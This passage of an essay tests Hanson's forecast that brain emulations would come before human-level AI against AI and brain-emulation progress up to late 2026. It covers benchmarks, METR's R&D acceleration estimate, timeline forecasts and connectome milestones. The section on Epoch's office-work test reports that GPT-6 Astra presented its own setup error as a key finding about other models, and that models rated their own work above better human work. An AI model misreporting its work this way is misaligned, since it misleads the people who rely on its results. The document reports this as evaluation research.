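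The square root alone doesn't make the em era last. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and three centuries divided by 316,000 is a little over eight hours, almost exactly the objectors' figure. The cost of such a team is a better defence of a long em era, but a smaller team would still be quick. A million ems at a thousand times human speed cost as much as a billion at normal speed, which an em economy of tens of billions could afford. Even if they are only average researchers, they supply a million times the old effort, so with the square root they do three centuries of work in under four months.

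Hanson therefore needs his two other objections. One is that fast ems would speed up every field that doesn't have to wait for slow physical processes, so AI would gain little on the rest of the economy and the ten doublings would take less time. The other is that most useful innovation doesn't come from formal research. He argued that if it did, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, and the data show at most a modest effect.

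Alexander thought the evidence for diminishing returns was weak. He found that the study the book cites related crop yields to government research funding. He said that other studies find much larger effects from private research money, and that a study of agriculture couldn't support such a general claim. Both sides are extrapolating far beyond ordinary research budgets, to a kind of workforce that has never existed.

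Shulman, in the debate with Yudkowsky, had described the feedback that worried him. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulation software, *h* the available hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as *s* does. If *e* doubles whenever *s* doubles, *s* grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it grow ten times as fast. Shulman was writing about better ems, but a similar loop could drive AI research, and Hanson left it out of his calculation. Hanson replied that profits from ems give their makers no special advantage at finding further improvements, since anyone with money can invest in research. That bears on whether one project pulls ahead of the others, but it doesn't limit how fast all of them together might reach AI.

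### The sum when AI comes first

All of this assumes that ems arrive while AI is still far off. The length of the em era, in doublings, is the number between now and human-level AI minus the number between now and the first ems. The table varies both numbers, assuming the economy doubles every fifteen years before ems and every month after. The first row is Hanson's example. The next two combine the ends of his range for AI with his estimate of roughly a century for ems. The last uses the 36-year median that AI Impacts obtained from machine-learning researchers.

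| Years to AI at today's pace | Years to first ems | Doublings to AI | Doublings to ems | Length of em era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 20 | 10 | 10 months |
| 200 | 100 | 13.3 | 6.7 | About 7 months |
| 400 | 100 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 20 months |
| 36 | 100 | 2.4 | 6.7 | None |

In the last row AI arrives 64 years before ems, so there is no period when ems are the only machines that can do human work. Hanson's adjustments for slower hardware, diminishing returns and growth from the number of ems could lengthen such a period but not create one, and the economy's monthly doublings and the ems' thousandfold speeds begin only once ems exist.

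Even if ems come first, their era could also be short. If AI has covered 95 percent of Hanson's twenty doublings when the first em starts work, one doubling remains, which lasts a month on Earth, or a single career for a typical em.

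## What deep learning achieved against Hanson's yardstick

How long an em era could last depends on how far AI has already come. Extrapolating the answers to Hanson's survey of AI researchers at a constant pace gives a forecast for 2026 that can be compared with what AI systems now do.

Claire Cardie told Hanson in 2013 that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. At that rate, one percent a year, the field would now be a third of the way there. Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate for language was 10 percent, which would be 15 percent today if progress had continued at the same rate. Extrapolated the same way, Hanson's own 2012 estimate for probability in AI rises from 5–10 percent to 8.5–17 percent, and Melanie Mitchell's estimate for analogical reasoning rises from 5 percent to 8.5 percent.

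Language software is much more than a third of the way to human level. In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that the field still had far to go on "deeper question answering". By 2023 it was hard to name a standard language-processing task on which the best models fell below human level. Software also improved at analogical reasoning. Mitchell had built a program called Copycat to solve letter puzzles, such as working out what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". In an informal trial of ten such puzzles around 2023, an OpenAI model got nine right.

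The evidence is thinner for physical work. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at under 1 percent in 2014, and we can't infer from a model's skill at computer tasks whether a robot can clear a table. This matters under Hanson's rule because he thought a broadly capable AI would need human-level ability in most subfields. AI Impacts similarly assumed, when it turned the survey answers into dates, that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

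Hanson published his estimate in August 2012. He thought the field had roughly the right mix of theory and application, and doubted that a perfect mix would speed it up by more than a factor of two. A few weeks later a neural network called AlexNet won a yearly image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers usually date the deep learning boom from that result. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a far larger network in about a week. The twenty years that Hanson's first respondents averaged over therefore ended just before the pace changed.

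In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 67 percent of machine learning researchers thought progress was speeding up, compared with four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. Answers from researchers who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole as their subfield implied human level 32 years after 2020, compared with 44 years for those in narrow subfields. That seems odd, since human-level machine learning ought to include the narrow subfields and so take at least as long. It makes more sense if the first group was thinking of one method that was improving many subfields together.

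### From predicting text to doing work

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict text. Developers split huge quantities of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. A network with random weights that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has an error of about 10.8 per token. The training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the error, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch of text.

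The network learns grammar and arithmetic without anyone programming them in, because they lower its prediction error. If a page contains "17 × 24 =", the best prediction is 408, and a network that can multiply will make it more reliably than one that has only memorised common sums. The same goes for predicting the next line of a computer program or the last step of a proof. Since people have written about nearly everything they do, a very wide range of skills helps in predicting their writing.

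The second step is to do this on a larger scale. As developers add weights, text and computing power, the error falls along a fairly smooth curve, so they can estimate the gain before they pay for it. Larger networks can also do things that smaller ones trained the same way cannot. Between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000. Developers also learned to choose the text more carefully, including how much of it should be code. Google's PaLM 2 paper credits eighteen people for the data, more than it credits for the network's architecture.

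After this training, a network only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

Then they use reinforcement learning, which rewards results. They set a problem that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and the network makes many attempts. The training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. On longer tasks, an attempt can include running code, reading the error messages and trying again. The reward depends on whether the answer works, not on whether a person would have written it, so this stage can make a model better than the people whose writing it learned from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for one of the strongest models of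 2026, credits the company's years of work on the text-prediction stage, on reinforcement learning and on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its users and makers intend.

### The route missing from the 1994 choice

Hanson's 1994 comparison with old software allowed for rewriting a program or porting it. Training is a third way. Suppose a firm cannot access the code of its accounting package but has kept every ledger the package produced, along with the receipts that went in. It could take a very flexible program and adjust it until it produced the same ledgers from the same receipts. Its programmers would not need to understand accounting or the old code.

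Like porting a brain, training a neural network needs no theory of intelligence. Porting copies the brain's mechanism, which takes a scan and a model of every kind of cell, while training copies what people produced, mostly in writing, and that record was already digital. Training still needed enough hardware, which fell in price for reasons that had little to do with AI until the AI boom.

A brain scan would also capture one person, including memories that person never mentioned, whereas a language model draws on millions of writers and reproduces none of them in particular. The model learns little of the skills that people seldom put into words, like gripping a wet plate or judging which of ten correct findings a reader will care about. Hanson could have counted language models as a kind of AI, but his AI forecast would then have needed to allow for them. His survey couldn't do that, because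 he asked how fast each subfield had progressed under the old methods.

### Mathematics, software and research in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude, and published no paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean code, which lets a computer check every step of the proof.

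Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified the proof as correct.

Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Breitner, who built one of the checkers, calls it AI-written in *Riemann con leche* (2026). But according to Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he directed the search. He started in an easier setting, then moved to another that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore shows what a strong model can do with an expert guiding it, which is less than an independent AI mathematician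 but far more than anything Hanson's respondents were extrapolating towards.

Results on standard tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must discover the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments by acting in them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Among current tests, ARC-AGI-3 is probably the closest to Mitchell's field of analogical reasoning, which Hanson's method would put at 8.5 percent.

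In software, the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, revised from their earlier estimate of 5.5 months. At the newer rate, it grows six- to eightfold in a year.

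Task length is a better yardstick than a veteran's impression because METR measures it, but with both, nobody knows how far there is to go. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to measure how much AI speeds up a company's existing programmers.

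Progress has also been quick on tasks outside programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win more than nine in ten runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its base difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had trouble winning at all. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes a task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

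AI research is the kind of work that most affects the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually close access to the company, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

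Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers, and METR says much of what it saw could plausibly be read in several ways. Anthropic's own statements fit the general picture. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. To meet it, progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

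If METR is right, trained networks have started something like the feedback loop that Shulman described in 2008 for emulated researchers. Unlike emulated researchers, Anthropic's models already exist, but in some ways they are much less capable than such researchers would be, since they still depend on the company's human staff.

### A test on real office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how close AI models were to human level by giving them its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round covered six models and eleven tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders used the checklist they would apply to a human employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

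In October, the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent on the checklist. Epoch counts that as a failure because it would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. It also warns that the models may not be 65 percent of the way to automation, since they may be meeting the easier items first.

That warning also applies to Hanson's yardstick. A researcher's estimate that her field has covered 5 percent of the distance can be converted into years only if each percent takes about as long as the last. Epoch's models seem to have done the easy part first, which would make the remaining distance longer than one would infer from the score. The opposite happened in language, where a new method covered most of the distance much faster than anyone had covered the first 20 percent.

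One research task gives examples of the missing items. In a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included so much information that it obscured the chart's point. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

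Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings, and they rated their own work above better work by people. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on one job, analysing a data centre.

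The result is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much office work a firm can hand over to AI, but weaker evidence that the gap will last. Epoch's staff work is one small sample, heavy on research and writing. The test also slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch removes tasks they can already handle. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65 to 82 percent in under a month. Epoch's Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job and failed on every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

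Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similarly mixed verdict from his own use of Fable 5.2. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and calls the model "almost" that. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, which most jobs include. He finds the model's remaining weaknesses at computer-based tasks harder to describe than before, because simple errors and made-up facts no longer explain them.

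### How soon

The most detailed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) moved the group's dates sharply earlier. The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

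Their main reason was METR's estimate. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the change, AI alone has sped the company up about 1.7-fold (2^0.8). In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff at AI companies say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now. The date moves later when they also require the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

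The group wrote the update quickly and admits that it may contain errors. Most of the projections rely on METR's partly redacted report, so they share much of their evidence, and the group has only preliminary ideas about why its earlier model missed. Hanson extended a slow stretch of progress and got the date badly wrong. The AI Futures Project is extending a fast stretch, and could be wrong in the other direction if the speed-up is temporary. Its advantage is that it extends the trend over one or two years, while Hanson extended his over centuries.

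| Forecast made | Who | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 107 machine-learning researchers, extrapolated by AI Impacts | Human level in the typical subfield | Median 2056 |
| 2019 | Hanson, interviewed by AI Impacts | Human-level AI | At least a century away, perhaps several |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, in the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers | Median mid-2028 |
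| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely 2027 |
| November 2026 | Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation |

The rows describe different milestones, so they aren't exactly comparable, and Cotra presents her forecast as what the simplest extrapolation implies. But the order of arrival doesn't depend on which recent forecast is best. If the machines the AI Futures Project expects within about a year took ten years instead, they would still arrive in the mid-2030s, while Hanson expected the technologies for emulation "within roughly a century".

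### The 2023 scorecard

The 2023 retrospective on the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate examines predictions in the ebook that later events could test. For each one, it considers whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Almost certainly not | A promising approach | Yudkowsky, clearly |
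| Will AI or ems arrive first? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, a small point |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No, so gains stay with one project | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress need huge computing power? | Mostly no, since algorithms matter far more | Yes, to a large extent | Hanson |
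| Must AI inherit what people already know? | A good enough design can skip most of it | Yes | Unclear |
| Will a simple design work across many subjects? | He later said he had predicted this | He expected many separate tools | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes, about ten | No, from thousands of small ones | Leans to Hanson, but depends on the reading |

Cyc was the clearest win for Yudkowsky. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AI programs learn slowly because they know too little, so his team typed in facts by hand in a form that a program could reason with. The company now counts 25 million of these facts. In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's size and scope. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all its English names with meaningless strings to see what the system could still do. He thought it would keep a little simple mathematics and lose everything about the real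 world. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Language models have since overtaken it without using its database.

Hanson's clearest win was on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet closely fits that description, as does much of the growth in training that followed. Yudkowsky could reply that cleverer researchers would have needed less hardware, and according to the retrospective, he seems to still think so. Still, a 2008 reader who believed Yudkowsky would not have expected companies to spend so much on chips.

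The verdict on sharing is easier to dispute. Yudkowsky, looking at the many incompatible AI designs of 2008, expected two systems' learned concepts to be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most industries, and they did. Most developers now use neural networks, mostly transformers. They reuse one network's learned representations in another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. But several readers of the retrospective pointed out that averaging generally requires networks with a common starting point and early training, and that companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

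The unclear items depend on what each man meant. On human knowledge, Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 without any human games and surpassed human players, who had studied the game for centuries. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. But DeepMind later began training its program for the video game StarCraft II on records of human games, and developers train language models on as much human writing as they can find. Reinforcement learning has since made the question harder to settle, because a 2026 model learns first from human writing and then from its own attempts.

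Yudkowsky later said that he had argued in the debate for simple designs that generalise widely, and that systems like the language model GPT-3 supported his view. The retrospective found no clear statement of that argument in the text.

The retrospective concludes that Hanson did "a little better", with a range from about even to much better depending on how the reader weighs the topics. The author cautions that the sample is small and that giving the Cyc prediction a lot of weight makes the two even. The retrospective also covers only questions that had strong evidence by 2023, and its author skimmed parts of the debate that seemed irrelevant. Finding clear predictions in 700 pages was so painful that the author advises readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without citing specific forecasts.

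The two points Hanson got right, on computing power and sharing, help explain why he got the timing wrong. If success depends on running old methods on more hardware, progress will jump when the hardware gets cheap enough, even after decades of slow work on the methods. And if an improvement to one system helps all the others, subfields will speed up together. Hanson's survey treated each subfield as progressing separately at its own steady pace. His general views about technology gave him good reason to doubt that method, but he didn't apply them to his survey.

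### Which came first

Neither full human-level AI nor an em exists yet, so it is technically undecided which will come first, and Hanson's bet with Fox is still running. His estimate of the pace of AI progress, however, was wrong. By his method, a typical subfield would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and language would be at most a third of the way there by now, but models already write, translate and answer questions at least as well as most people.

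The gap Hanson assumed between ems and other AI has also closed, at least for work at a computer. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI is less than halfway to human level when ems appear. If the first em started an office job tomorrow, it would compete with models that many firms already use for coding and data analysis, and that in the best case pass 82 percent of Epoch's checklist. Ems would keep an advantage in judgement and in anything that people do but don't write down, and might earn well from it for a while. But they would not start with most of the world's jobs still open to them, which Hanson's economy requires.

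The uploads-first premise could still come true if AI stayed below human level long enough for brain scanning, which is much further from its goal, to catch up. A technical limit could hold AI back, but there is little sign of one in the 2026 results. Governments or companies could also hold it back deliberately. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace in frontier AI, followed by an international agreement. For ems to come first, such an agreement would have to last until emulation succeeds, which may take decades, and allow emulation research to continue.

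## How close brain emulation is in 2026

Nobody has yet emulated the nervous system of a worm with 300 neurons, and a person has about 86 billion. Two surveys of the field, seventeen years apart, describe the work in similar terms, so comparing them shows roughly how fast it has progressed.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. They described success as a series of levels. A complete scan and a list of the brain's parts come first. Next comes a model with the general kinds of activity found in any brain, such as deep sleep. Later levels add the full behaviour and learning ability of the species, and then the memories and skills of one individual. Hanson's em has to reach the level above that, an emulation that can "perform all the tasks required for some normally human job".

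In an informal poll, most participants thought a model would have to track the firing of individual neurons, and possibly the voltages and chemical concentrations inside them, but not individual molecules. They assumed that the finer details average out. If those details don't, a practical emulation is impossible.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to run a human brain model in real time. If modeling the firing of neurons was enough, they estimated 2019 on the price trend for supercomputers and 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. If the model also needed the voltages inside each neuron, the estimates were 2033 and 2068 respectively. A project with a billion dollars could start 11 to 19 years sooner. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modeling voltages was enough, and emulation of simple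 mammals one or two decades earlier.

These dates cover only the hardware. The two authors thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold the field back, and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) added funding, scanning and neuroscience to the forecast and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all.

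### Recording, mapping and fitting

The second survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into three parts. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, with electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They map the wiring after death by slicing the brain, imaging the slices and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. Then they build a computer model and adjust it until its neurons behave like the recorded ones.

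A very simple model neuron helps to explain why they need both kinds of data:

τ · dV/dt = −V + Σ wⱼ · sⱼ(t)

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, *sⱼ(t)* is the signal arriving from neuron *j*, and *wⱼ* is the strength of the synapse between them. The constant *τ* sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* drops back to zero. A wiring map shows which synapses exist and gives some idea of their strength, but it doesn't give *τ* or the threshold, so the modeller has to choose values that reproduce recorded firing. Real neurons are much more complicated. According to Schons, who led the 2025 project, even one model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values, and a detailed one can have millions.

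In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. They hoped researchers would learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its image. Nobody has yet done this, so the 2025 survey gives equal weight to recordings from living animals.

### Worm, fly, mouse and human

The worm *C. elegans* has had a complete wiring map since 1986, and researchers have now mapped about ten individual worms. Recording neural activity is harder. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it can't move and less than a third when it can, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and tracking software loses the cells. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and steers a simulated body in a realistic zigzag.

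Even a perfect wiring map would miss much of how neurons signal to each other. One team activated the neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often took routes the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and it took five years to digitise the wiring of one fly's brain. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used that map to model feeding. They sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let activity spread through the network. The firing patterns matched those of real flies reasonably well. But as Schons notes, most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

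Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, went further in March 2026. It connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model neurons follow a rule much like the equation above, and this fly cannot form memories either.

The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and the largest detailed map of it covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. Microscopes can follow roughly a million mouse neurons at once, though too slowly to catch every firing. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, described a model of 230,000 neurons from the visual cortex.

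Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, at the resolution needed to see synapses, and have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. A 2024 simulation at Fudan University included all 86 billion neurons. It ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is a good test of whether computers can handle that many neurons, but it does not copy the researcher's mind.

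The table sets the 2008 milestones against this progress.

| Milestone in the 2008 roadmap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simulation of a whole animal, with brain, body and surroundings, from general data about its species | Partly reached for the worm and the fly |
| Proof that a scan is enough to work out what each neuron does | Not reached |
| Complete inventory of a nervous system, including the electrical properties of its cells | Wiring only, for the worm and the fly |
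| Automated pipeline from tissue sample to running model | Not reached, since people still correct the tracing |
| Emulation of one particular worm | Not reached |
| Emulation of an insect or snail that can learn | Not reached |
| Emulation of a mouse or rat | Not reached |
| Emulation of a larger mammal, then a human | Not reached |

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a good test for an insect or snail emulation, which is to train the animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training. No one is close to trying this. Emulating an invertebrate looked ready to attempt in 2008, but according to Schons it is still three to eight years away.

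### Why data is the bottleneck

The fly shows that computing power has little to do with the delay. A consumer gaming computer can run 140,000 simple model neurons, but there is still no complete emulation of a fly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier in its short summary, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Recording a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons assumes that a full recording needs 200 measurements a second from every neuron, or 14 billion for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a person. Recording would therefore have to improve 700-fold for the mouse and 860,000-fold for the human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has improved about a hundredfold since 2008. If that pace continued, full recordings would be possible for a mouse around 2050 and for a human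 in the 2070s.

Recording every neuron probably won't be possible in large living brains, because electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and microscopes can't see single neurons deep inside. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose collecting recordings, wiring and chemical data from the same small animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. Researchers would then apply what they learned to large brains, where they can map the wiring after death but can't record everything beforehand. This is the hardest step to put a date on, because nobody knows whether the relationship they find in a fish will hold in a person.

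Small animals may need a lot of data too. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms predicted the worms' brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how fast the errors shrank as data increased, the survey estimates that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Why fixed synapses rule out a job

Most brain models keep every synapse at the strength it had in the scan, but synapses in a living brain change all the time. Some changes fade within seconds, while others take minutes or hours to develop and can store a memory for much longer. Over days, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, a human emulation without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer.

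Such an emulation could not hold a job. If a manager explained a new client's problem to it in the morning, it would forget the explanation well before noon. Like a person with severe amnesia, it would keep its old skills but could not add to them.

Language models also have fixed weights while they work, but companies still find them useful. This works because the program running the model feeds the whole conversation, or notes on it, back into the network at every step. A brain has no such transcript and stores most of what it remembers from an hour ago in its synapses, which the emulation holds fixed. An em could write notes for itself, but it would have to reread them every few minutes and would not improve with practice.

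Modellers need the rules by which each type of synapse changes. They can't watch the changes happen, because the microscopes that resolve synapses in detail require dead tissue, so each brain yields a single snapshot. The memo suggests growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, killing them at a chosen moment and reading out their state. A million such measurements would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, and nobody has tried to find the full rules for even one type of neuron.

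Small errors in an emulation could matter a great deal. Common drugs change mood and memory through modest effects on brain chemistry, and a difference of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An em with slightly wrong rules might start out like the person who was scanned but gradually change, like someone on a strong medication for years, which would matter to an employer who wanted a particular lawyer's judgement.

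### Dates and costs for mouse and human

Schons's dates for larger brains assume that a fly or fish emulation succeeds first, which he thinks would take about $100 million. He estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay the human emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

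The human estimate already assumes that scanning gets much cheaper. Scaling up from the current cost of mapping, Schons puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals. Hanson's economy needs emulations of particular people, with their memories. Those would come later still, and Schons gives no date for them.

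The case for optimism rests mainly on falling costs. Each neuron in the first worm map cost about $16,500 to reconstruct, compared with about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Expansion microscopy swells tissue to about twenty times its size, so researchers can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes. They can also stain particular proteins. A Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If the same factor held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7–21 billion for proofreading would fall to roughly $90–260 million. Schons, who found brain emulation absurd before these advances, now sees a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million.

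The results announced in 2026 don't change his dates much. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and partners. The map is valuable because it follows the wiring from the brain through the nerve cord in a single animal (Janelia, *Male CNS Connectome*), but the 2025 survey had already taken an earlier release of it into account. Eon's fly is a better demonstration than earlier ones, but it is missing the same piece.

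In November, Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the scientists plan to train the model on data they will collect over five years, and others question whether it is feasible or useful. A model that learns to predict brain data is closer to a trained network than to Hanson's em.

In May, the Allen Institute also described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and repeated the range of three to eight years for the fly and the larval zebrafish. One of its scientists was an author of the 2025 survey, so its forecast is not independent of the survey's. Still, the forecast date for human emulation has changed little, from "before mid-century" in 2008 to the late 2040s now, although the steps that were supposed to come first are running late.

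Schons expects AI to speed up some steps of brain emulation a great deal, but the pipeline has dozens of steps in sequence, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Forecast dates for human-level AI have moved earlier since he wrote. Faster AI progress would bring both technologies forward, but AI would have to be very advanced before it helped much with emulation as a whole, and by then human-level AI would already have arrived.

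### What an em would cost to run

Ems change the economy only if they are cheap to run. The most detailed estimate, from the LessWrong memo, is that one em would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

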